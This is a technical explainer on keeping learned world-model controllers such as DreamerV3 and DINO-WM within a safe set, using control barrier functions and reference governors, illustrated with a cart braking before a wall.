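# Keeping learned world-model controllers inside a safe operating set with control barrier functions and reference governors

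## World-model controllers and what it means to keep them safe

A world model is a learned model of a machine's surroundings that predicts what will happen next under a given action. Controllers that use one need no hand-written equations of motion. They learn from recorded observations, often camera images, and can train on predicted experience where real experience would be slow or dangerous to collect. The best-known family is Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. A Dreamer controller learns to maximize reward, and the basic design has no separate component for preventing collisions or spills.

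Control engineering has two devices for keeping a system inside a safe set. A control barrier function corrects the actions that a controller proposes. A reference governor corrects commands, such as a target position, before they reach an inner control loop that is already stable. Engineers developed both for systems whose equations and state they knew. With a world model, the equations are a neural network's approximation and the state is whatever the network extracted from the images, so it is an open question how much of the original assurance still holds.

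### DreamerV3, step by step

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presented DreamerV3, and *Nature* later published the work as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) uses DreamerV3's world model for actions that combine a discrete choice with continuous settings.

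That world model is a recurrent state-space model, which means that it carries a running memory from one time step to the next. With x for the observation, a for the action and h for the memory, each step consists of three computations:

```
memory       h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
prediction   ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
correction   z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
```

The sign ~ means that the network outputs a probability distribution and the program draws a sample from it. The memory takes in the previous latent state (the compressed description of the situation) and the previous action. The model predicts the present latent state, ẑ, from the memory alone. When the camera image arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce the corrected latent state, z. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and the last action was to brake. Then ẑ describes where a braking cart should be by now,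 and z corrects that prediction using the image. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts the same model to search for situations where trained controllers fail, uses the statistical terms "posterior" for the distribution of z and "prior" for that of ẑ. The distance between the two is a natural running measure of model error, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) builds a safety filter on it.

The memory matters because a single image shows the cart's position but not its speed, and whether the cart can still stop depends on its speed.

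Other networks take h and z as input to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training adjusts all of these at once on stored experience. One part of the loss penalises errors in those outputs. Another pulls the prediction ẑ towards the corrected z, and a term with a tenth of that weight pulls z towards ẑ, which makes the encoder's descriptions easier for the model to predict. Hafner and colleagues switch off both pulling terms whenever the gap falls below 1 nat (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), because the model could otherwise make prediction trivially easy by encoding too little. Training therefore deliberately leaves some disagreement between ẑ and z, so a bound on model error has to come from something other than convergence. No term in the loss concerns safety as such. A detail that covers few pixels and earns no reward, such as the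 edge of a glass door, can be left out of z with almost no increase in the loss.

The controller itself consists of two more networks: an actor, which maps h and z to an action, and a critic, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Both learn in "imagination", using trajectories that the world model predicts. The program takes a latent state from stored experience, draws an action from the actor, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. It repeats this over a horizon of 16 steps, with no new images to correct its predictions. The critic's estimate accounts for rewards beyond the horizon, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ = 0.997 per step. Training shifts the actor towards actions that led to higher predicted totals.

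At run time, DreamerV3 encodes the image, samples an action from the actor and executes it, without searching over possible futures. The actor may therefore propose an action that its own world model would predict to end in a collision, and nothing in the control loop checks for this. Designers can add a penalty for harm during training, as *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) does, but a training penalty alone influences which actions the actor tends to choose without checking each one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the safety guarantees that each family of learning methods offers. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, and for model-based reinforcement learning it attributes safety to added parts such as barrier functions, safety filters or soft constraints.

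### Dreamer 4 and DINO-WM

Dreamer 4 is the latest version listed on Hafner's website. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it drops the recurrent memory of earlier versions. A separate network, the tokenizer, learns to compress video and then stays fixed. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, predicts the next compressed frame from a window of earlier frames and actions, which was 9.6 seconds long in the experiments with the video game Minecraft. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game. Training in imagination updated only the small output networks for policy and value. When the agent then played the actual game, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to obtain them.

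A frozen world model helps safety work because the encoder and dynamics that a safety certificate relies on no longer change while the policy trains. But the state that a safety function would have to read is now a window of up to 192 frames, whereas DreamerV3 has one compact vector. Predictions also take more computation. Each frame requires four passes through a network of 1.6 billion parameters, and the whole model runs at 21 frames per second on one H100 processor. A filter that compares several candidate actions before every step would quickly use up that capacity. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), updated since its first release, also describes slower sampling as the tradeoff for the more accurate model.

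Safety research has mostly stayed with the recurrent design or turned to *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which uses a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, without changing it. DINO-WM trains only a transformer that predicts the next latent state from the last few, with no reward model, actor or critic. At run time, the controller searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the encoded image of the goal. Because the encoder processes one frame at a time, a safety function cannot recover the cart's speed from the newest latent state alone. It needs several latent states or a speed sensor.

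*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a general form that covers both designs. It describes a world model as an encoder, which turns the predicted latent state and the new observation into the current latent state z, and a transition model, which turns z and an action into the next prediction. Here z stands for everything the controller carries forward, including DreamerV3's memory h. The experiments used a recurrent model in simulation and DINO-WM on a real robot arm, where only the safety filter used the world model. The nominal policy there, the controller that does the task before any correction, was either a separate network trained by imitation or a person steering the arm.

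### Failed, not yet failed, and still able to stop

The failure set contains the states that count as a violation, such as the cart having hit the wall or the contents of a bag lying on the table. A margin function ℓ is negative exactly on this set. Being outside the failure set is not enough for safety, because a machine with momentum can be outside it and still be unable to avoid entering it. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets from the bottom. Once the arm has yanked the bag up too fast, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, even though none have fallen yet.

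Suppose the cart is at position p with forward speed v, the wall is at 10 m, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 m/s². The cart fails if p exceeds 10, so ℓ = 10 − p. At 9 m and 4 m/s, ℓ is 1, so the cart has not failed. But it needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 m at this speed, and it has only 1 m left. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 0.27 seconds later at about 3.5 m/s.

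Subtracting the stopping distance from the remaining distance gives the function that ℓ fails to provide:

B = 10 − p − v²/4, for forward speed v.

| Position | Speed | ℓ | Stopping distance | B | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m/s | 5 | 4 m | 1 | can stop with 1 m to spare |
| 6 m | 4 m/s | 4 | 4 m | 0 | has to brake fully now |
| 9 m | 1 m/s | 1 | 0.25 m | 0.75 | can stop |
| 9 m | 4 m/s | 1 | 4 m | −3 | not failed, will hit the wall |

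The states with B ≥ 0 form the safety envelope because the cart can stay among them forever. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so B stays constant until the cart stops. Control theorists call such a set control-invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the system in it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set of states that have not yet failed is generally not control-invariant, so a margin function cannot simply replace a barrier function. For example, a classifier that recognises spilled sweets in an image is a margin function, and deriving a safety envelope from it requires further computation about what the machine can still do.

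An envelope need not be the largest possible. If the designer assumes the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/2 and the envelope shrinks to 10 − p − v²/2 ≥ 0, which is also control-invariant. This envelope excludes the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s, even though the cart could have stopped, so a filter built on it would intervene unnecessarily. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an envelope from a fixed backup policy. A state belongs to the recoverable set if running the backup from it for a given number of steps avoids failure throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. For the cart, the backup would be full braking, and the region would be standstill short of the wall.

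### What a guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee consists of a set, an assumption about the model and a conclusion about the real machine. For the cart, the set is B ≥ 0. The assumption is that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and the filter has the true position and speed. The conclusion is that a cart that starts in the set, under a filter that brakes in time, never passes 10 m. Suppose a wet floor halves the braking. At 6 m and 4 m/s, the formula still gives B = 0, which means a stop exactly at the wall, but the real cart needs 8 m to stop and hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s. The mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee fails because the braking assumption is false.

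When the model is learned, most of the difficulty is in the assumption about its error. Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to state this assumption, either as a bound on the error or as a probabilistic description of it. Much of the work on image-based controllers does neither and reports experiments instead. As a result, "safe" in this literature can mean safe if the error stays within a bound, safe with some probability, or safe in the experiments reported, and these claims are easy to confuse.

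A proved guarantee covers every trajectory that meets its assumptions. Mootz and colleagues cite a proof by Lutkus and co-authors that a barrier function on the latent state keeps the real system safe if it includes a margin proportional to the model error ε. This error is the largest gap, over a whole region of states, between the encoded true next state and the model's prediction. The largest gap measured in a thousand test drives may underestimate ε, because the next drive could produce a larger one.

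Mootz and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that a new unsafe action gets through the filter with probability at most δ. They set the filter's threshold using the scores of known unsafe actions held out of training. This procedure, called conformal calibration, requires at least 19 unsafe examples for δ = 5% and 99 for δ = 1%, but no bound on ε. It assumes that the unsafe actions met in use resemble those in the calibration set (technically, that their scores are exchangeable). This is a demanding assumption because a filter that changes what a machine does also changes the situations the machine encounters. The error rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. The theorem bounds the chance of leaving the recoverable set in a single step, so the risk over a thousand steps can be far larger than δ.

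Other safety results are empirical and have not been proved. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered imitation policy. They add that even a perfectly computed filter of this type would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. In their later work, a real robot arm completed its task safely 80% of the time with a barrier-function filter, compared with 38% with a filter that switches abruptly to a backup policy. These results apply only to the robots and tasks tested, but we may learn more about a particular robot from a careful trial than from a theorem whose ε nobody can compute.

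### Where the two devices sit

```
Action filter
  camera → encoder → z → actor → proposed action
         → [barrier filter] → motors → cart

Command filter
  camera → encoder → z → actor → desired reference r
         → [reference governor] → governed reference g
         → inner loop → motors → cart
```

In both arrangements the cart's motion produces the next image, and the filter or governor needs its own access to z or to a measured state. In the upper arrangement, the actor proposes an acceleration, and the filter changes it as little as possible while limiting how fast B may fall. In the lower one, the actor issues a target such as 9.8 m, and a conventional position controller turns the target into motor currents many times a second. The governor might first pass on 8.5 m, then raise the target as the cart slows. Schoellig and colleagues write a feedback controller as a function of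 the state and a reference. The governor changes the reference going into that function, whereas a barrier filter changes a controller's output. If a manufacturer has sealed the inner loop, the reference may be the only signal that can still be corrected.

With either device, the world model must record the action the motors carried out, because DreamerV3's memory takes the last action as an input. If the filter replaced "coast" with "brake" but the memory still holds "coast", the model predicts the next state of a coasting cart while the real cart is braking. The resulting gap between ẑ and z looks like model error, but it comes from recording the wrong action.

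## How a control barrier function corrects an action

The cart can stop before the wall as long as B = 10 − p − v²/4 stays at or above zero. A control barrier function lets B fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so it acts earlier than a filter that does nothing until B reaches zero and then brakes fully.

### Why it is enough to limit the fall of B

For a system that evolves continuously, the barrier condition is

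dB/dt ≥ −λB,

where the designer chooses the decay rate λ > 0. A large B may fall quickly, and at B = 0 it may not fall at all. To prove that this keeps the state in the envelope, multiply B by e^(λt). The derivative of the product is e^(λt)(dB/dt + λB). The condition makes this non-negative, so the product never drops below its starting value. Hence B(t) ≥ e^(−λt)B(0), and a B that starts at or above zero stays there.

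A world model predicts in steps, so it needs a discrete-time version. Write f(s, a) for the state one step after s under action a. The condition is then

B(f(s, a)) ≥ αB(s), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

After k steps, B is at least α^k times its starting value, so again it cannot become negative. *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* (Agrawal and Sreenath, 2017) extended barrier functions to discrete time in this way and applied them to a simulated walking robot. For steps of length Δt, the two conditions match when α = e^(−λΔt), which is close to 1 − λΔt if the step is short. The effect of the retention factor α therefore depends on the step length. At 10 steps per second, α = 0.9 guarantees that B is still at least about 35% of its starting value after one second. At 100 steps per second, the same α guarantees almost nothing beyond B ≥ 0 after one second.

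The continuous proof assumes that the inequality holds along the whole trajectory. If a filter enforces it only inside the envelope, a trajectory could reach B = 0 with dB/dt = 0 and then leave the envelope. *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the theory by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), rules this out with two requirements. The gradient of B must not vanish on the boundary, and the controller must be Lipschitz continuous, so that a small change in state changes the action by at most a proportional amount. The discrete proof avoids this problem because each step that starts in the envelope also ends in it.

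If the condition also holds outside the envelope, a negative B rises back towards zero, so the system recovers after a disturbance pushes it out. The cart cannot recover this way, because its B changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/2), and making B rise would take harder braking than the 2 m/s² available.

Earlier barrier methods required that B never decrease anywhere in the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object that this is too restrictive in the interior. The cart would have to brake fully whenever its wheels turned, even 9 m from the wall. Other methods imposed a condition only on the boundary, but the resulting control law is discontinuous, and the system may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

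### The smallest correction

The filter looks for the action closest to the nominal one that meets the condition:

```
minimise     ‖a − a_nominal‖²
subject to   B(f(s, a)) ≥ α B(s)       in discrete time
        or   dB/dt ≥ −λ B              in continuous time
```

A nominal action that already passes goes through unchanged.

In continuous time, the correction is easy to compute for control-affine machines, a large class whose motion has the form ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)a. F and G can be nonlinear in the state, but the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, dB/dt = ∇B·F + (∇B·G)a. The state is fixed when the filter runs, so this is a linear function of a, and the allowed actions lie on one side of a plane. Minimising the squared distance to the nominal action under linear inequalities is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in real time. With a single condition and no limits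 on the action, the filter needs no solver. If the nominal action misses the condition by an amount d, the correction is d·c/‖c‖², where c = ∇B·G, which is the shortest step to the plane. *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (Ames, Notomista and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula of this form. For the moving cart, the corrected action is the smaller of the actor's proposal and 2(λB/v − 1).

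In discrete time, the constraint applies B to the next state, which depends on the action, so the curvature of B affects whether the constraint is convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed actions is also allowed. For control-affine dynamics, the constraint is convex only if B is concave, as Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) point out in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*. The cart's B is concave, and its constraint is convex. For a robot driving towards a pillar, the constraint is not convex, because the robot may pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two actions leads into the pillar. Solvers take longer on non-convex problems and may settle on the worse of the two detours. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that the constraint can be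 non-convex even when the dynamics are linear. With a world model, f and usually B are neural networks, so nothing guarantees that the constraint is convex.

There are several ways around this. Usevitch and colleagues find the point of the obstacle nearest to the robot, place a plane between the two with a small buffer, and require the next state to stay on the robot's side. This makes the constraint convex, and the filter computes a new plane at every step. The method needs obstacles that fit inside a finite number of convex shapes, and at each step it forbids some safe positions behind the plane. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, use the fact that a robot outside a box need only be beyond one of its faces. Their filter uses the current state to select which conditions to maintain instead of imposing all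 of them. *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (2022) replaces the dynamics and the constraints with linear approximations at each time step.

For image-based controllers, Nakamura and colleagues approximate the optimisation by sampling. Their barrier filter draws candidate actions from a mixture of the nominal and backup policies, discards those that fail the condition, and executes the remaining candidate closest to the nominal action. On a robot arm with seven action dimensions, it scores 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms because a network rates a latent state and an action directly. When the filter instead used DINO-WM to predict each candidate's next latent state, 30 candidates took 115 ms and 50 exhausted the processor's memory.

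### The cart at 5 m and 4 m/s

Here B = 1. Let the filter act every 0.1 s and hold the acceleration a constant in between. The next position is 5.4 + 0.005a and the next speed is 4 + 0.1a, which gives

next B = 0.6 − 0.205a − 0.0025a².

If the cart coasts (a = 0), it moves 0.4 m closer to the wall and its stopping distance stays the same, so B drops from 1 to 0.6. Full braking (a = −2 m/s²) keeps B at 1. With α = 0.9, the next B must be at least 0.9, so the filter has to brake at about 1.49 m/s² or harder. With α = 0.5, the filter allows acceleration up to about 0.48 m/s². The continuous formula gives nearly the same limits on a, −1.5 m/s² for λ = 1 and 0.5 m/s² for λ = 5.

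Suppose the actor always outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the motor's maximum. The table compares two barrier filters with a filter that switches to full braking only when the proposed action would make B negative.

| Filter | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | B after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, α = 0.9 | −1.49 m/s² | −1.52 m/s² | −1.55 m/s² | 0.73 |
| Barrier, α = 0.5 | +0.48 m/s² | −0.75 m/s² | −1.36 m/s² | 0.13 |
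| Switch at the boundary | +2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | 0.18 |

The cart stays in the envelope in every row, but with the switch it goes from full acceleration to full braking within a tenth of a second.

### Smooth correction against switching

The switching design comes from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) states that controllers derived from this analysis do not let the safety value fall at all, so designers activate them only near the boundary. The paper's own filter instead lets the safety value fall gradually far from the boundary, as a barrier condition does, and takes about 3 ms to filter the steering and drive commands of a car at the limits of its grip.

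Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter using the same learned safety value. In simulation, a car had to steer past two round obstacles. Its nominal policy avoided them in 41 of 100 runs on its own and in all 100 with either filter. The average correction to the turn rate was 2.0 with the switching filter and 1.1 with the barrier filter. In the trials with the robot arm and the bag of sweets, nothing spilled with either filter. The switching filter succeeded less often than the barrier filter because it left the bag unlifted in 62% of the trials. The unfiltered policy had spilled in the same share of trials, so switching prevented the spills without adding any successes. The barrier filter's advantage depended on a smoothly varying barrier. When the barrier was learned from a plain classifier, the filter did no better than switching.

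A barrier filter can also get a machine stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how the correction can create undesired equilibria, where the system comes to rest away from its goal, and limit cycles, where it repeats the same loop forever. In the simplest case, a robot is heading for the exact centre of a round pillar, and the smallest correction removes its forward motion without adding any sideways motion, so it stops. The invariance proof still holds, because it guarantees only that the robot stays in the envelope.

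### Weak brakes and actions that take effect late

Both proofs assume that some available action meets the condition at every state the system reaches. The filter checks the condition only for the next moment (Dallas and colleagues call standard barrier filters "myopic"), so B has to account for what the machine can do. The cart's B does, because the limit 2(λB/v − 1) never requires more than 2 m/s² of braking while B ≥ 0. Suppose the designer had assumed brakes of 4 m/s² and used 10 − p − v²/8 instead. At 7.5 m and 4 m/s, this function equals 0.5, so the state appears safe. With λ = 1, the filter requires 3.5 m/s² of braking, but the brakes supply only 2, and the cart needs 4 m to stop with 2.5 m left. Clipping the command to what the brakes can deliver would hide the violation of the condition without fixing it.

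The usual remedy is to build B from a backup manoeuvre. In the survey's version, the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, follows it from each state, and sets B to the lowest value the margin function reaches along the way. For the cart under full braking, ℓ = 10 − p is lowest at standstill, where it equals 10 − p − v²/4 in terms of the starting state, which is the B used so far. Ames and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the result is a valid barrier function and the manoeuvre always satisfies the condition. *Barrier Function Overrides* describes the same construction in discrete time. This construction is conservative, since a car that could swerve but not stop counts as unsafe if the manoeuvre is braking. For most machines, B has no closed formula, so the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of B numerically.

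For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the region where the barrier condition and the actuator limits can both be met, and uses linear programs to certify that a chosen region lies inside it. *Integral Control Barrier Functions* instead treats the action as part of the state and filters its rate of change, so a limit on the action becomes another barrier.

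A related failure occurs when the action does not affect B soon enough. If a designer used ℓ = 10 − p as the barrier, its derivative would be −v, which does not contain acceleration. The condition would become v ≤ λ(10 − p), and if it failed, no action could immediately restore it. The problem persists in discrete time because acceleration shifts the next position by only 0.005a. At 9 m and 4 m/s, a filter with α = 0.9 would require braking at 60 m/s².

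Control engineers say that this constraint has relative degree two, because the action first appears in the second derivative. The remedy in the survey is an exponential control barrier function, which adds an intermediate function for each missing derivative. For the cart it is

ψ = dℓ/dt + λ₁ℓ = λ₁(10 − p) − v.

The filter lets ψ fall no faster than λ₂ψ, which requires a ≤ λ₂ψ − λ₁v. As long as ψ stays non-negative, ℓ satisfies its own barrier condition and stays non-negative too. Both ψ and ℓ must start non-negative, and λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive. *Iterative Convex Optimization* uses discrete-time barriers of this kind for any relative degree.

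This construction does not account for the cart's braking limit. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s has ψ = 1, and the filter requires braking at 3 m/s². To keep the required braking within 2 m/s² at speeds up to 4 m/s, λ₁ can be at most 0.5. Then ψ ≥ 0 requires 8 m of free track at 4 m/s, twice the distance the cart needs to stop. For a machine with tight actuator limits, the backup-manoeuvre barrier is usually the better choice if it can be computed.

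### Conflicting constraints and the time between updates

Two barrier conditions can conflict even when each can be met alone. For example, if a second cart follows close behind the first, its barrier condition might forbid the first cart from braking harder than 1 m/s², while avoiding the wall requires at least 1.49 m/s². One remedy is to build a single barrier for both dangers by following the backup manoeuvre and recording the smaller of the two margins. The barrier's envelope then excludes states from which that manoeuvre would lead to a collision with either the wall or the second cart.

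The designer can soften a requirement that concerns the task rather than safety. In the cruise control of Ames, Xu and colleagues, the program may miss the desired speed by the amount of a slack variable, which is penalized, but the distance to the car in front remains a hard constraint. Adding slack to one of two safety conditions would also let the solver find an action, but it would give up the guarantee for that condition.

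Digital control introduces a different error, which can occur even when the model is exact. The continuous condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer calculates an action and holds it until the next update. In the cart example, with λ = 20 and updates every 0.1 s, the first limit is 8 m/s², so the actor's 2 m/s² passes and B falls to 0.18. The second limit is −0.29 m/s². Accelerating at that limit satisfies the condition at the instant of calculation, but holding it for the full step lowers B to −0.18, and the cart will then hit the wall at about 0.85 m/s even under full braking.

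The discrete condition avoids this because it evaluates the effect of the whole step. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) keeps the continuous form and tightens it, using Lipschitz constants to allow for changes between updates. The discrete condition checks only the ends of steps, so it can miss a violation between them. A robot moving at 10 m/s covers a metre in a 0.1 s step, so it could be in front of a thin post at one check and behind it at the next. Shorter steps help, and so does enlarging the post in the model by the distance the robot can cover in one step. The cart needs neither, because B changes in only one direction while the cart rolls forward at constant acceleration.

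### When the solver finds no action

If the search finds no allowed action, it may have missed one, which is a real risk with sampling or a non-convex problem. It is also possible that none exists, either because B is not a valid barrier function there or because the state has already left the envelope. In the first case, the filter can use a backup action, which is always allowed inside an envelope built from a backup manoeuvre. The filter keeps this action ready and executes it when the search finds nothing. Nakamura and colleagues' filter does this with its learned safety policy, although there is no proof that a learned policy's action is allowed.

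Outside the envelope, no solver setting helps because the cart cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the condition. At 9 m and 4 m/s, B is −3, and the condition with λ = 1 requires 3.5 m/s² of braking, but the brakes provide at most 2 m/s². Full braking is still the right action because it lowers the impact speed. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) assumes that some action always satisfies the condition with a fixed positive margin, so that small errors don't rule out every action. The cart has no margin at B = 0, where full braking only just satisfies the condition. Designing for brakes of 1.5 m/s² would create a margin when the cart is moving.

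## How a reference governor corrects a command

A reference governor corrects the cart's target, whereas a barrier filter corrects its acceleration. Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021) describe the governor in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* as a safety supervisor for set-points from a human operator or a higher-level planner. In a world-model controller, the actor is that planner. Kolmanovsky and Li point out in *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors* that engineers are often reluctant to replace a controller they know well. A governor lets them keep it and adds only constraint handling.

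### A stable loop that overshoots

Suppose the cart's position controller produces the acceleration

a = ω²(g − p) − 2ζωv,

where g is the governed reference. The first term pulls the cart towards g like a spring, and the second damps its motion. The natural frequency ω sets how fast the loop responds, and the damping ratio ζ sets how much it swings. Take ω = 0.4 rad/s and ζ = 0.5. For any constant g the cart eventually comes to rest at g, but on the way it overshoots. Starting from rest, it overshoots by the fraction exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) of the distance to the target, which is 16.3%.

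The wall is at 10 m, and the actor's command is also exactly 10 m. It would be acceptable for the cart to rest there, but if the loop received this command directly, the cart would reach the wall after 6.0 s, still moving at 1.2 m/s.

### The admissible set

Whether a reference is safe depends on the cart's state when it receives the reference, so the admissible set contains pairs of a reference and a state. A pair (g, s) belongs to the set if every later output meets the constraints when the loop starts in state s and g stays constant. A reference of 10 m is admissible if the cart is at rest at 10 m, because the cart stays there, but not if it is at rest at 0.

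The governor can constrain the motor command as well as the position. From rest at 0, the loop's first acceleration is ω²g, where g is the reference. With ω = 0.4 rad/s and a reference of 8.6 m, that is 1.4 m/s², which the motor can supply. A faster loop with ω = 1 rad/s would need 8.6 m/s², but the motor's limit is 2 m/s², so the governor would have to limit the first reference to 2 m. Kolmanovsky and Li give a similar example for a spacecraft. Its attitude controller, with a damping ratio of 0.4, would respond to a one-radian turn command with a torque of about 7.6, while the limit is 0.5. The governor turns such steps into ramps, which also keeps a flexible appendage from bending too far.

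For a linear loop, the set is easy to write down. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016) survey the theory in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*. The predicted output k steps ahead is a linear function of the present state and the reference, so "position at most 10 m after k steps" is one linear inequality in s and g. Each k adds another inequality, so there are infinitely many. The usual remedy is to tighten the constraint on the final resting position by a small fraction ε. With ε = 1%, the cart's reference may never exceed 9.9 m, which leaves a margin of 0.1 m. Once the predicted position stays within this margin of its resting point, no later step can violate the constraint, so a finite list of inequalities is enough. The proof assumes that the loop is stable, the constraint set is bounded, and the whole state can be reconstructed from the constrained outputs.

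*Reference Governors and Maximal Output Admissible Sets for Linear Periodic Systems* (Ossareh, 2018) describes a trade-off in choosing ε. A very small ε can make the list of inequalities very long, while a large one excludes references that would have been safe.

### The scalar governor

At each update, the simplest governor moves the reference from its previous value towards the desired one as far as the admissible set allows:

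```
g(k) = g(k−1) + κ (r − g(k−1))

with the largest κ in [0, 1] for which (g(k), s(k)) is admissible
```

The governor passes the desired reference to the loop unchanged when κ = 1 and keeps the old reference for that step when κ = 0. For a linear loop, it can find κ without a solver. Since s(k), g(k−1) and r are known, each inequality has the form a + bκ ≤ c. The governor computes (c − a)/b for every inequality with b > 0 and sets κ to the smallest result, or to 1 if every result exceeds 1.

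If the first pair of reference and state is admissible, an admissible κ exists at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. If (g(k−1), s(k−1)) is admissible, the whole trajectory from s(k−1) under a constant g(k−1) meets the constraints. The cart's next state, s(k), is the second point on that trajectory, so the rest of the trajectory also meets the constraints. The pair (g(k−1), s(k)) is therefore admissible, which means κ = 0 is available. The same argument applies at each step. For a cart at rest at 0, a first reference of 0 gives an admissible first pair.

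The argument also works if the governor uses a simplified inner approximation of the admissible set. Garone and colleagues describe removing almost redundant inequalities and tightening the rest, which can cut the online computation by a factor of ten with some loss of performance. The search may then find no κ that satisfies the simplified inequalities at some steps. Keeping the old reference is still safe, because the governor accepted it from inside the full admissible set.

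The proof assumes that the loop moves as the model predicts. Kolmanovsky and Li allow for bounded disturbances by admitting only pairs that stay safe under every disturbance within the bound, which makes the set smaller. A model that changes during operation is harder to handle, because the old reference may stop being admissible when the model is updated, as Oveissi and Goel (2026) note in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*. The proof also assumes that the constraints don't change unexpectedly. If a person steps in front of the cart, the reference the governor is holding may lead the cart into them.

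### From 0 to the wall

From rest at 0, the cart peaks at 1.163 times the reference, so the largest first reference is 10/1.163, or about 8.6 m. The table shows a governor that updates every 0.1 s and uses ε = 1%.

| Time | Position | Speed | κ | Governed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.86 | 8.6 m |
| 3 s | 3.9 m | 1.9 m/s | 0 | 8.6 m |
| 6 s | 8.6 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 | 8.6 m |
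| 9.1 s | 10.0 m | 0 m/s | 0.93 | 9.9 m |

The governor holds the reference constant during the approach. Its first choice already puts the predicted peak at exactly 10 m, so any increase before the peak would push the cart past the wall. After 9.1 s the cart has stopped at the wall and is about to swing back. The governor can then raise the reference to 9.9 m, where the cart settles.

Garone and colleagues state that, in general, the governed reference reaches the desired reference in finite time if the desired reference stays constant and lies strictly inside the tightened limit. The loop then behaves as if it had no governor. Otherwise, the governed reference stops at the nearest admissible point on the line towards the desired reference, as it does here at 9.9 m. A fixed smoothing filter in front of the loop could also prevent the collision, but it would slow every command, including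 those that were already safe.

### Command governors

Suppose a robot on a factory floor is asked to move 10 m towards a wall and 4 m along it. The scalar governor applies one κ to both coordinates of this reference, so if the wall limits the first movement to 86%, the robot also covers only 86% of the second for now. A vector governor gives each coordinate its own κ. A command governor replaces the interpolation with a search for the admissible reference closest to the desired one. For linear loops with linear constraints, this means solving a quadratic program at each update.

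The command governor responds faster than the scalar governor when there are several references, and it is easier to start. The scalar governor must be given a safe first reference, whereas the command governor finds one itself if one exists. The extended command governor plans with a reference made up of a constant part and a part that fades away. It could set the cart's final target to 9.9 m from the beginning and start with a lower command to limit the overshoot. Garone and colleagues report that this gives a faster response and lets the governor start from more states, but requires a larger optimisation.

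### Loops that are not linear

A finite list of inequalities usually can't describe the admissible set of a nonlinear loop exactly. Kolmanovsky and Li describe three substitutes. The designer can use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never grows while the reference stays constant. A classifier can learn from simulations which pairs of state and reference are safe. The governor can also simulate the loop at every update and find κ by repeatedly halving the search interval.

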